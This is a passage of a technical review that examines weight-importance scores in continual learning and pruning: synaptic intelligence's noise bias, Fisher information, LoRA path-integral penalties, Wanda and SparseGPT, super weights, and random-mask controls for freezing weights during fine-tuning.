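Computing the exact gradient would take a pass through all the training data at every step, so training programs use the gradient of a minibatch, a small random sample. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) gives the usual rule for SI. After each step, the program multiplies the minibatch gradient by the change in the weight and subtracts the result from that weight's running total. When the task ends, it sets negative totals to zero.

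*Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) found a bias in this rule. The minibatch gradient is g + σ, where g is the gradient over all the data and σ is random noise with mean zero. In plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, the weight moves by −(g + σ). The correct credit for the step is g(g + σ), which averages g². But the program computes both the gradient and the movement from the same minibatch, so it records (g + σ)², which averages g² plus the variance of the noise.

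This can be much larger than the quantity SI is supposed to measure. If g is 0.1 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct credit averages 0.01 per step and the recorded credit averages 1.01. Zenke and colleagues knew that noise would inflate the scores and recommended a smaller c to compensate. But noise adds more to the scores of weights with noisier gradients, and a smaller c can't correct for that because it scales every score by the same factor.

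Benzing compared three versions of the score to find out which part of it makes SI effective. The standard version uses the same minibatch for the gradient and the parameter movement. The unbiased version takes the gradient from a second, independent minibatch, so the noise in the two factors is unrelated and averages out. The noise-only version is the difference between these two, so it multiplies each movement only by gradient noise. If SI worked because it tracked the fall in loss, the noise-only version should have performed badly.

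| Importance score | Permuted MNIST accuracy | Split CIFAR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Noise only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Unbiased path integral | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Square root of Adam's average | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| Memory aware synapses | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

Permuted MNIST consists of ten tasks with shuffled pixels, and Split CIFAR is the sequence of six photograph tasks that Zenke and colleagues used. The figures are averages over three runs for Permuted MNIST and ten for Split CIFAR, with standard errors of at most 0.3 points. Removing the noise made SI worse on both benchmarks, while keeping only the noise did no harm and slightly improved the result on Split CIFAR. When Benzing summed the scores over all weights, the noise part was five to six times as large as the unbiased part.

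He concluded that SI relies on its bias and not on the path integral. The experiment shows that the noise is enough for SI's performance, but not that the path integral is worthless. The unbiased version came within 0.6 points of EWC on Split CIFAR, and the comparison doesn't include a network trained without a penalty, so we can't tell how much each score contributes to the accuracy.

The unbiased version may also measure the path integral poorly. It is right on average, but the two noisy gradients make it imprecise for any single weight. Benzing found that its total over all weights closely matched the total from the full gradient. This suggests that bias is small, but it doesn't show that the individual scores are precise, because errors in millions of weights can cancel in a total.

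### Why the noise resembles Fisher information

Gradient noise can identify important weights. At the end of training, the average gradient is close to zero because examples that push a weight up balance examples that push it down. But if the output is sensitive to a weight, individual examples still produce large gradients, so the variance of the minibatch gradient is large. It is small for weights that barely affect the output. Fisher information measures the same sensitivity.

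SI's formula already showed the connection. The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that under plain gradient descent, a weight's credit is the step size times the sum of its squared gradients. Zenke and colleagues also noted the resemblance to the empirical Fisher, but stressed that they summed over the whole path instead of measuring at its end.

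The square root comes from Adam, which both Zenke and Benzing used. Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients that Li and colleagues used in place of the Fisher diagonal. If noise dominates, the credit recorded for a step is roughly proportional to (g + σ)²/√v. Over many steps, the numerators add up to roughly a multiple of v, so the total is roughly proportional to v/√v = √v. The SI score therefore approximates the square root of Fisher information.

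Benzing checked this weight by weight. On Permuted MNIST, the correlation between the SI score and √v was almost 1. On the first Split CIFAR task, it was about 0.99 before the division by squared distance and about 0.9 after. The correlation was weaker on later tasks, where a strong penalty also affected how the weights moved, but it returned to nearly 1 when he weakened or removed the penalty.

He also predicted that if SI depends on noise, larger minibatches, which have less noise, should damage it more than they damage a score based directly on squared gradients. When he raised the minibatch size from 256 to 2,048, SI's accuracy fell to 96.2% on Permuted MNIST and 70.0% on Split CIFAR, while a version of the √v score adjusted for large batches reached 97.1% and 74.4%. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because two scores can be correlated without working for the same reason.

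A weight's SI score thus depends on choices that have little to do with what the finished network can do. Benzing lists the learning-rate schedule, optimiser and batch size among them. In an extreme case, an optimiser that divided each step by the squared gradient would give every weight the same score. The score also grows with the number of training steps, so SI may underrate what the network learned from a small dataset.

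Memory aware synapses (MAS), the score that Liu and Chang criticised, turned out to be similar, although it seems to have little in common with SI or EWC because it needs no labels and no record of training. For each reference example, MAS takes the derivative of the sum of the squared outputs with respect to each weight. A weight's score is the average absolute value of this derivative over the examples.

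But a confident classifier gives nearly all its probability to one class, and that class dominates the sum. The derivative is then roughly proportional to the gradient of that class's log-probability. The MAS score therefore averages absolute gradients, while Fisher information averages squared gradients. If the gradients are normally distributed around zero, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of the average square. Benzing found a correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher diagonal of around 0.9 on Permuted MNIST and nearly 1 on Split CIFAR. He used the predicted probabilities as the outputs, while the published MAS code seems to use the raw class scores. He reports that the raw-score version performs equally well and is also related to Fisher information.

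Benzing's results largely rule out counting any agreement between EWC, SI and MAS on which weights to protect as independent confirmation, at least for small image networks trained with Adam. The peer-reviewed version, *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2022), reaches the same conclusions. Taking the square root of the Fisher values doesn't change the order of the weights, so a mask that freezes the top 1% freezes the same weights either way. SI's order can differ somewhat, mainly because SI divides by squared distance.

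Taking the square root makes a penalty more even. In the example with two copies, removing one copy raised the other's Fisher value more than 20,000-fold, but raised the square root of that value only about 150-fold. However, a score that approximates √v at the end of training still shrinks when the network becomes confident. The exact path integral avoided this problem in the example, but the scores researchers compute in practice are mostly noise and may not avoid it.

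### A path integral for language models

Song and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-J-6B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They first trained each model with LoRA on general text for five passes and recorded a path-integral score for each entry of the adapted matrices. They then trained it for another five passes on questions about science (SciQ), everyday physics (PiQA) or medicine (MedMCQA). In this second run, a penalty with an extra coefficient for each layer pulled high-scoring entries towards their values at the end of the first run. They measured general ability by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

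The table shows perplexity on general text and then accuracy on the new task, for LLaMA.

| Training | SciQ | PiQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 / 95.10% | 4.94 / 48.53% | 4.94 / 18.50% |
| LoRA on the task | 5.05 / 96.20% | 5.43 / 48.75% | 5.04 / 53.69% |
| LoRA on general text, then the task | 5.31 / 96.10% | 5.58 / 46.91% | 5.15 / 53.12% |
| LoRA with EWC | 4.88 / 96.30% | 4.98 / 48.45% | 4.79 / 56.39% |
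| LoRA with path-integral penalty | 4.64 / 97.10% | 4.90 / 51.14% | 4.64 / 55.80% |

The path-integral penalty gave lower perplexity than EWC on all three tasks, and higher accuracy on two. The pattern was the same for GPT-J, but with smaller differences in perplexity. After fine-tuning on SciQ, for example, GPT-J's perplexity was 3.35 with the path integral and 3.38 with EWC, compared with 3.28 before any fine-tuning.

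The accuracy figures are less informative than they look. PiQA offers two answers per question, so if the grading was conventional, 51% is about what guessing would score. MedMCQA offers four, and LLaMA started below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its large gain probably came from learning to format an answer.

Song and colleagues took 1.15 hours to compute path-integral scores for GPT-J and 1.19 hours for LLaMA, compared with 27.17 and 25.97 hours for Fisher information. (Elsewhere they give 22 hours for Fisher information on GPT-J.) However, they computed Fisher information on 20,000 texts. Van de Ven found that 500 examples were nearly as good as the full set for small image classifiers. Language models may well need more, but if the time is proportional to the number of texts, 500 would take about 40 minutes.

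Storage fell from 22.65 to 3.5 gigabytes for GPT-J and from 11.97 to 1.3 for LLaMA, apparently because the method scores fewer weights. At four bytes per score, scoring all six billion of GPT-J's weights takes roughly 22.5 gigabytes, while scoring only its query and value matrices, two of the matrices in every attention layer, takes 3.5. Fisher values for those matrices alone would take up the same space.

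LLaMA's general perplexity fell from 4.94 to 4.64 after training on SciQ and MedMCQA. Retention can't explain an improvement on the original model. Most likely, the first run improved the model on general text, and the penalty then kept it close to that improved state. Comparing the final model with the original therefore measures new learning as well as retention.

The first run also limits what we can learn from the scores about older abilities. A model that guessed uniformly among 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8, and a perplexity of 4.94 corresponds to a loss of 1.6, so pretraining lowered the loss by roughly 10.2. Reducing perplexity from 4.94 to 4.64 lowers the loss by another 0.06. Even if the scoring run produced all of that reduction, an exact path integral would divide up less than 1% of the total fall. If a model learned to add during pretraining and the scoring run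 leaves the relevant entries unchanged, those entries get no credit. A record kept during pretraining would not have this gap.

Minibatch noise may partly explain why the method works. Song and colleagues trained on batches of 20, so by Benzing's reasoning noise could easily dominate their scores. If so, the scores would mostly reflect how sensitive the model's output on general text is to each entry, much as Fisher information does. Taking the gradient from a second minibatch, as Benzing did, would show how much of their result depends on the path integral.

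Perplexity is also a weak test for an emerged capability. Suppose a model uses some ability to predict one token in 10,000, and fine-tuning lowers the probability it gives the correct token in those cases from 0.99 to 0.01. The loss on each of those tokens rises by 4.6, but the average loss rises by only 0.00046. A perplexity of 4.64 would become 4.642, so the ability could disappear without changing any figure in the table.

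To test whether the scores mattered, Song and colleagues removed parts of the method. Without the layer coefficients, LLaMA's perplexity after SciQ rose from 4.64 to 4.75. Without the scores as well, it rose to 5.31. But this last version had no penalty, so the comparison shows that some penalty helps, not that it has to be stronger on high-scoring entries. A uniform penalty, with its strength tuned separately, might have achieved much of the improvement.

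*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* overstates the case against uniform penalties when it says they would prevent the network from learning the new task. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' digit experiment, a uniform penalty did leave the network too little freedom to learn the second task, but that task required a new solution because the images were scrambled. A pretrained language model learning to answer medical questions may need to change much less.

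Recent work on LoRA gives this suspicion some support. *L2-LoRA* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) penalises the size of the added LoRA weights, more strongly in lower layers than in higher ones. It reports better performance on new tasks and less loss of pretrained knowledge than ordinary LoRA. The penalty is not strictly uniform, but it does not use a separate importance score for each weight. Replacing each of Song and colleagues' scores with the average for its layer would test directly whether the differences between scores within a layer matter.

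## Are the weights that score low really unneeded?

Pruning removes low-scoring weights, so it is a more severe test than fine-tuning of whether the network needs them. The fraction of weights removed is called the sparsity.

### Five pruning scores

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, |w|. It needs no reference data, but it doesn't account for the input that the weight multiplies. A small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on an input that is usually close to zero.

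Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced in 1989, estimates how much the loss will rise when a weight is deleted. If training has converged, the gradient is about zero, so changing the weights by d raises the loss by about ½dᵀHd, where H holds the second derivatives of the loss. Deleting weight i means dᵢ = −wᵢ. If we ignore interactions between weights, the score is

½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ².

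With Fisher information in place of H, two saturated copies of a mechanism can again both score near zero.

Optimal Brain Surgeon (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) keeps the interactions and lets the other weights adjust to make up for the deletion. Minimising ½dᵀHd while holding dᵢ at −wᵢ gives the score

wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

H is far too large to compute for a language model, so two methods from 2023, Wanda and SparseGPT, work on one layer at a time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, give the objective as minimising ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖², where W is the layer's original weight matrix, Ŵ is the pruned matrix, and X contains the layer's inputs on the reference data (which pruning researchers call calibration data). Wanda, which some protection methods borrow for freezing, gives the weight in row i and column j the score

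|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j. SparseGPT's score is

Wᵢⱼ² / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ,

with a small constant on the diagonal of XXᵀ so that the inverse exists. These are the two older scores applied to a layer's output instead of the loss. For this objective, Optimal Brain Damage gives the square of Wanda's score and Optimal Brain Surgeon gives SparseGPT's. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights, while Wanda leaves them alone.

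Suppose three weights feed one output. The first two have strongly correlated inputs (0.9), and the third has a large input unrelated to the others. The table averages over the reference data instead of summing, which doesn't change the ranking.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average squared input | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Magnitude score | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
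| Wanda score | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SparseGPT score | 0.19 | 0.19 | 4 |

Magnitude pruning would delete weight 3 first, while the other two methods would delete it last. Deleting weight 1 and changing nothing else causes an average squared error of 1. SparseGPT scores weight 1 at only 0.19 because increasing weight 2 from 1 to 1.9 removes most of that error. A low SparseGPT score therefore means that other weights can replace a weight if they are adjusted, not that the weight can be deleted on its own.

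Wanda and SparseGPT measure changes in a layer's output, so their scores don't shrink when the model becomes confident. But they don't measure whether a change in that output affects any of the model's answers.

The choice of score greatly affects how much performance a model keeps after pruning. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity and measured how much of its original performance it retained on general text, common sense, code and mathematics. On average, it retained 9.5% with magnitude, 34.0% with Wanda and 40.0% with SparseGPT, the last two calibrated on web text from the C4 dataset. When a model fails after magnitude pruning, the cause may therefore be a bad choice of weights rather than a lack of redundant ones.

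### The Junk DNA study

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) proposed that small weights look useless on easy tasks but hold knowledge that hard tasks need. The title refers to DNA that doesn't code for proteins, which biologists dismissed as junk until they found that some of it regulates cells. The team varied task difficulty in six ways, mostly using Vicuna, a family of chat models, but also RoBERTa-Base, an older and much smaller language model.

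| What varied | Tests | Model | Easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of fine-tuning data | GLUE | RoBERTa-Base | More to less |
| Answer options | MMLU | Vicuna-7B | 2 to 4 |
| Length of the text containing the answer | TriviaQA | Vicuna-7B | Short to long, then no text |
| Worked examples in the prompt | MMLU | Vicuna-7B | 5 to 0 |
| Human lead over the model | PIQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA | Vicuna-13B | 17.53% to 60.43% |
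| Form of the answer | MMLU, FreebaseQA | Vicuna-7B | Choosing an option to stating a fact |

They pruned by magnitude and measured the drop in each score as a fraction of the unpruned model's score. On the easier versions, they could remove roughly the smallest 10–15% of weights without much harm. For instance, removing 14% of Vicuna-7B's weights didn't lower its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, when the prompt included five worked examples, but did lower it when the prompt included none. The same amount of pruning did more damage on harder versions. Wanda and SparseGPT produced the same pattern, and they improved on magnitude pruning more for easy tasks than for hard ones.

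Yin and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning could repair the damage. They compared four ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa models:

- train all the weights
- freeze the small weights at their pretrained values and train the rest
- set the small weights to zero and keep them there
- set the small weights to zero but let them grow back during training

The first two did better than the last two. Letting the weights grow back didn't restore what pruning had removed, so their original values mattered as well as the number of adjustable weights. Freezing did surprisingly little harm. Fine-tuning worked just as well with the smallest 90% of weights frozen on three easier tasks, and with up to 70% frozen on three harder ones.

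Any protection method that scores weights by magnitude would freeze the large weights and let new training overwrite the small ones, even though the small ones need to keep roughly their old values. However, Yin and colleagues go too far when they call the damage irreversible. They fine-tuned on individual tasks, with far less data than pretraining uses, so longer training on broad text might still repair it.

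### Do small weights store hard abilities?

The results show that small weights can't be removed together without damage. They don't show that these weights store abilities that only hard tasks use, because hard tasks leave less margin for error and any damage may show up on them first.

Part of the pattern can come from how Yin and colleagues measured the drop. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30% of multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest. It scores 65% with two options and 47.5% with four. If pruning cuts the share it knows to 20%, the scores fall to 60% and 40%. The relative drop is 8% with two options and 16% with four, even though the model has lost the same knowledge. Errors that compound over a long answer have a similar effect. If pruning lowers the success rate per step from 0.99 to 0.97, success on a three-step problem falls from 97% to 91%, but on a 30-step problem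 it falls from 74% to 40%.

Yin and colleagues' best reply to this objection is a comparison with quantization, which stores every weight less precisely instead of deleting some. If pruning harms hard tasks first only because they have less margin, quantization should too. Yin and colleagues report no clear sign that it does, but they tested only one quantization method, GPTQ, in two of the six settings. They supported the contrast with rank correlations between the amount of compression and the damage, where 1 means that more compression always did more harm.

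| Task version | Pruning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Short text supplied (20%) | 0.987 | 0.316 |
| Longer text supplied (60%) | 0.975 | 0.399 |
| Full text supplied | 0.996 | 0.794 |
| No text supplied | 0.996 | 0.799 |
| Two answer options | 1.0 | 0.666 |
| Three answer options | 1.0 | 0.799 |
| Four answer options | 0.979 | 0.872 |

These numbers measure how steadily performance on each version gets worse, not how much more it drops on a hard task than on an easy one, and pruning makes performance worse on almost every version. For quantization, the correlations rise with difficulty, as we would expect if the easier versions had enough margin to absorb small errors.

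Another result in the same paper weakens the contrast. Yin and colleagues compressed Vicuna-7B by keeping only the strongest directions in each weight matrix, which doesn't single out small weights. The correlations were still between 0.90 and 0.96, closer to those for pruning than to those for quantization, so steady decline is not specific to removing small weights.

Later studies found that quantization hurts harder tasks more, which Yin and colleagues did not find. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that storing the weights and intermediate values of a 32-billion-weight model in 4 bits each lowered accuracy by 4.17% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, by 1.40% on MATH-500, and not at all on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports average losses of 15.18% on MATH and 7.16% on GSM8K. Since quantization alters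 both large and small weights, its effect on hard tasks can't show that small weights store the abilities those tasks require. The quantization contrast therefore does little to answer the margin objection.

Quantization and pruning may still differ in their effects. According to the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), quantized reasoning models mostly keep their abilities, while aggressive pruning makes performance collapse at moderate sparsity. But pruning might do more damage overall. A fair comparison would quantize and prune models to the same general loss, then compare them on hard tasks.

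### How pruned reasoning models fail

Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before You Prune*, used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. With ordinary pretraining text as reference data, the pruned model scored 89.4% on GSM8K, a drop of 3.3%, but it lost more than 10% on every harder test and scored 24.2% on AIME. This repeats the Junk DNA pattern in a newer model, with a better importance score than magnitude.

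Nguyen and colleagues examined how pruned models fail by giving them difficult MATH-500 problems that the same models had solved before pruning.

| Outcome | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Did not finish | 3.8% | 16.8% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |

Nearly all the additional failures came from answers that never ended. At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the unfinished answers on MATH-500 already contained the correct result, typically 13% of the way through. The model then kept generating text and often fell into a loop. On AIME problems, raising the token limit from 16,384 to 65,536 hardly changed accuracy.

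At 60% sparsity, the pruned model could still predict where to stop. Nguyen and colleagues fed the pruned models the unpruned model's solutions and measured the probability of the marker that ends the chain of thought. At the point where the unpruned model had stopped, this probability was 0.92 at 60% sparsity but only 0.04 at 70%.

A drop in the pass rate can therefore overstate how much reasoning ability pruning has removed. However, most of the unfinished answers did not contain the correct result. Nguyen and colleagues also report that 93.5% of the finished answers at 60% sparsity were right, but the model probably finishes more often on easier problems.

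The attempted repairs also suggest that the failure to stop explains only part of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards finishing. For the 14-billion-weight version at 60% sparsity, this raised the average score on two mathematics tests and one coding test from 44.0% to 47.1%. The score before pruning was 71.9%, so the vector recovered about a ninth of the loss. Training with LoRA, restricted to the surviving weights, raised the coding score from 37.6% to 51.8%, compared with 73.2% before pruning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that heavy pruning removes some capability and that restoring it requires new training.

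These experiments are only indirect evidence about emerged capabilities, because DeepSeek directly trained these models to reason at length, using chains of thought written by a larger model.

### Reference data and the abilities that survive

Xu and colleagues show how much the choice of reference data matters for pruning. They pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens each time, and changed only the source of the sequences. The table shows the percentage of original performance retained, averaged over eight random seeds.

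| Reference data | General text | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| Equal mixture of all four types | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

With scores from C4, the model lost nearly all its programming ability while keeping most of its common sense. With scores from the equal mixture, it kept about half its programming ability and lost one point on general text. The network had enough spare weights to preserve both abilities much better, but the C4 scores did not identify them. Testing only common sense would have missed the difference. In one comparison of four reference sets, common-sense accuracy varied by only 2.85 points, while the share of programming ability retained varied by 51.9 points.

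SparseGPT uses the reference data both to choose which weights to delete and to adjust the ones that remain, so these results don't isolate the effect of the choice. Wanda uses the data only to choose, so it tests that effect more directly. Switching from C4 to the equal mixture raised Wanda's retention of programming ability from 1.3% to 14.7%. The choice of weights therefore depends on the data, but much of the larger effect under SparseGPT probably comes from the adjustment.

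The choice of reference data matters less when pruning is light. At 30% sparsity, SparseGPT retained 93.3% of overall performance with C4 and 97.9% with the equal mixture. At 60%, it retained 40.0% and 58.8%. The 30% results are good evidence that many low-scoring weights can be removed together, provided the remaining weights can be adjusted.

Xiang and colleagues found similar trade-offs in their reasoning model. Using worked mathematics solutions instead of pretraining text as reference data raised accuracy on the harder mathematics tests by 7.1 to 8.4 points. But it lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 2.2 points to about 24%, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Using the model's own solutions, including its chains of thought, raised the GPQA score to 35.1%. Removing the chains of thought from this data eliminated the advantage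 over ordinary worked solutions.

As reference data, the model's own wrong solutions worked almost as well as its right ones, with an average of 40.6% across three hard tests compared with 41.3%. This makes sense for a score based on a layer's inputs. To identify the weights that reasoning uses, the reference data have to put the layers in the same states as reasoning does, and a failed attempt can do that too.

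Better reference data help pruned models, but only partly. *OBC-Prune* (2026) selects reasoning data by their effect on the final outcome. With these data, the 7-billion-weight model scored about 46% at 70% sparsity but still collapsed at 80%. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested pruned models in nine languages and found that they could often pick the right option when they couldn't produce the answer. Balanced multilingual reference data improved both scores but left a gap of about 44 points between them. A weight that looks redundant on a multiple-choice test may therefore be needed to write the same answer.

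Xu and colleagues found that the equal mixture also did better on benchmarks that shared no task with their main tests or their reference data. This gives some hope that the mixture also protects emerged capabilities nobody has noticed, at least if they resemble the known ones. The programming result is less encouraging, because programming ability almost disappeared when the reference data was C4, a standard choice that barely exercises it.

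### Super weights

Deleting a single weight can ruin a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such a weight in an early layer of Llama-7B and called it a super weight. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer, and none had more than six.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
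| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Delete the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| Delete the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Delete the super weight but restore its activation | 50.09% | 720.57 |

Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so magnitude alone does not identify it. The super weight matters because it multiplies an unusually large input. Wanda's score is a weight's size multiplied by the size of its input, so it would probably rank the super weight very high.

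The product is a huge activation that later layers receive almost unchanged. It has the same size and position whatever the prompt. Without the super weight, the model gives far more probability to common words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the model originally gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the weight was removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

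A signal that is the same for every prompt carries no information about any particular question, so it can't contain the answer. It seems to keep the rest of the network within its working range. To test how much of the damage came from losing this signal, Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight and restored the activation. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because the restored model's score matches the original to two decimal places on two of the seven tests but remains far below it on the other five. If those two entries are copying errors, the recovery on the remaining tests is about 31%. Either way, much of the super weight's effect must come from something other than this activation.

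In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. In five other models they deleted the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but magnitude is a poor way to find super weights, so those models may have super weights that the test missed.

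Their results for OLMo-7B also help distinguish weights that carry a capability from weights that keep the network running. Deleting two super weights raised the model's perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, so it could no longer predict ordinary text. But it still correctly answered 60.5% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a school science test, compared with 73.3% before the deletion and about 25% for guessing. Much of the knowledge needed for those questions must have survived in the other weights. This doesn't hold for every model, since the smaller OLMo-1B's score fell almost to the level of guessing.

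Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the highest-ranked weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to about 25% in both OLMo models. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B, accuracy rose from 60.65% to 64.18%. The random control used a single seed, and most of the highest-ranked weights were merely large, not super weights in Yu and colleagues' sense. Still, the result suggests that important weights are not necessarily good ones to train.

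Some newer models spread their computation across many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Wesel (2025) deleted candidate super weights from several such models and reported the results in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text, and it still scored above chance on 570 MMLU questions when Wesel compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. Like OLMo-7B, it kept some of its ability to identify the right answer.

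*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small number of whole experts whose removal severely damages a model, particularly its mathematical reasoning. Their role is evidently much broader than mathematics. Wesel found Qwen3-MoE's super weights inside the same three experts, and deleting those weights turned even advice about feeling sad into strings of repeated digits. Mathematical reasoning may suffer most because it requires long answers, which leave little margin for error.

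## Does protecting high-scoring weights work better than protecting random ones?

A protection method can reduce forgetting even if its scores are meaningless, because freezing a third of the weights at random prevents some of the change that causes forgetting. A random-mask control measures this effect by freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights and training the rest in the same way. Only retention above the control's level is evidence that the scores are meaningful.

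Suppose the damage to old abilities is a sum with one term per weight, as it is when the weights' movements are small and independent. Freezing a random 35% of the weights then removes 35% of the damage on average, provided the other weights move no further than before. Using a good score to freeze the 35% with the largest terms removes much more. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' uniform penalty served as a similar control for EWC, but Song and colleagues had no equivalent for their path-integral penalty.

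The comparison also has to include acquisition (performance on the newly trained task), because freezing every weight would prevent all forgetting but also all learning.

### An experiment with the control

*What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) compared six ways of choosing which weights to freeze, one of them random. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion weights. Fine-tuning used 150 invented facts, each giving a made-up entity a year, founder, place or count. Acquisition was the share of these facts for which the model ranked the right answer above nine wrong ones of the same kind. Retention was the model's lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, and two science tests, ARC-Easy and SciQ. Guessing scores about 0.25 on each.

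Aguilar froze all the attention weights before applying any of the six masks, each of which froze 35.2% of the weights in every feed-forward matrix. The feed-forward layers alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately. The figures are averages over nine random seeds.

| Frozen weights | Retention | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.577 | – |
| None | 0.263 | 0.988 |
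| Attention only | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention + random | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention + RIA | 0.429 | 0.990 |
| Attention + Wanda | 0.458 | 0.987 |
| Attention + SSU | 0.487 | 0.988 |
| Attention + drift-value | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention + empirical Fisher | 0.511 | 0.989 |

RIA (relative importance and activations) is a pruning score similar to Wanda. SSU (source-shielded updates) freezes whole columns, each holding all the weights that multiply one input. Drift-value is Aguilar's own score.

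Protecting the weights ranked highest by the best scores works clearly better than protecting random ones. Fisher closes 0.085 of the 0.151 gap between the random mask and the original model, or about 56%. Drift-value closes 50%, Wanda 21% and RIA 2%. Drift-value beat the random mask in all nine seeds, by 0.076 on average with a standard error of 0.006. The difference between Fisher and drift-value was too small to count under Aguilar's rule, which requires a difference of at least 0.031 and at least twice the standard error.

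But most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning didn't depend on a score. The Fisher mask retained 0.248 more than training all the weights. Based on the two controls, freezing attention accounts for 0.093 of that and the random mask for another 0.070. The remaining 0.085, about a third, came from using Fisher scores to choose the weights.

Drift-value also had the higher average retention on five other models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Across all six models, it closed 40% to 60% of the gap between the random mask and the original. On one of them, SmolLM2-1.7B, the gain of 0.029 fell just short of Aguilar's threshold, and a smaller model from the same family showed no clear gain.

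The size of the gain depends on how much damage is left to prevent. Across fifteen settings, drift-value recovered 20% to 46% of the retention that attention freezing had failed to save, beyond what the random mask recovered. Aguilar had chosen a learning rate to stress retention. At half that rate, attention freezing left only 0.088 to recover on Qwen3-1.7B, and choosing by drift-value added 0.028, again too little to count, so a score may add almost nothing when fine-tuning is gentle.

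A harsher test used DINOv3, a vision model that Aguilar trained to recognise objects from clouds of 3D points. Training all the weights reduced its accuracy on ordinary images from 0.728 to 0.025. Freezing attention and a random 35.2% of the feed-forward weights left accuracy at 0.187, compared with 0.233 when choosing the feed-forward weights by Wanda and 0.440 by drift-value. However, freezing the whole original network and adding 10% more feed-forward units for the new task, which requires no scores, kept accuracy at 0.725, and the model learned the new task nearly as well.

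### An accidental mask

Aguilar estimated that at the main learning rate, ordinary rounding would cancel typical training steps for 35.2% of Qwen3-1.7B's feed-forward weights. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, values near 0.04 are about 0.00024 apart, so if a training step changes a weight of 0.04 by 0.0001, the result rounds back to the old value. Smaller weights have finer spacing, so the same step does move them.

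Ordinary bf16 training can therefore freeze the largest weights unintentionally, as if they were masked. Most of the language runs avoided this by using stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small steps survive on average. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drift-value policy retained 0.524 with stochastic rounding and 0.625 with ordinary rounding, out of an original 0.642, and learned the new facts equally well with both. That difference of 0.101 is larger than the 0.078 gained on the same model by choosing weights by drift-value instead of at random. A study that compares two methods using different number formats may mistake an effect of rounding for an effect of the importance score.

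When Aguilar deliberately froze the largest weights, retention was no better than with random masks of the same size, so the benefit of rounding doesn't come from large weights being especially worth freezing.

### Deleting a weight and moving it

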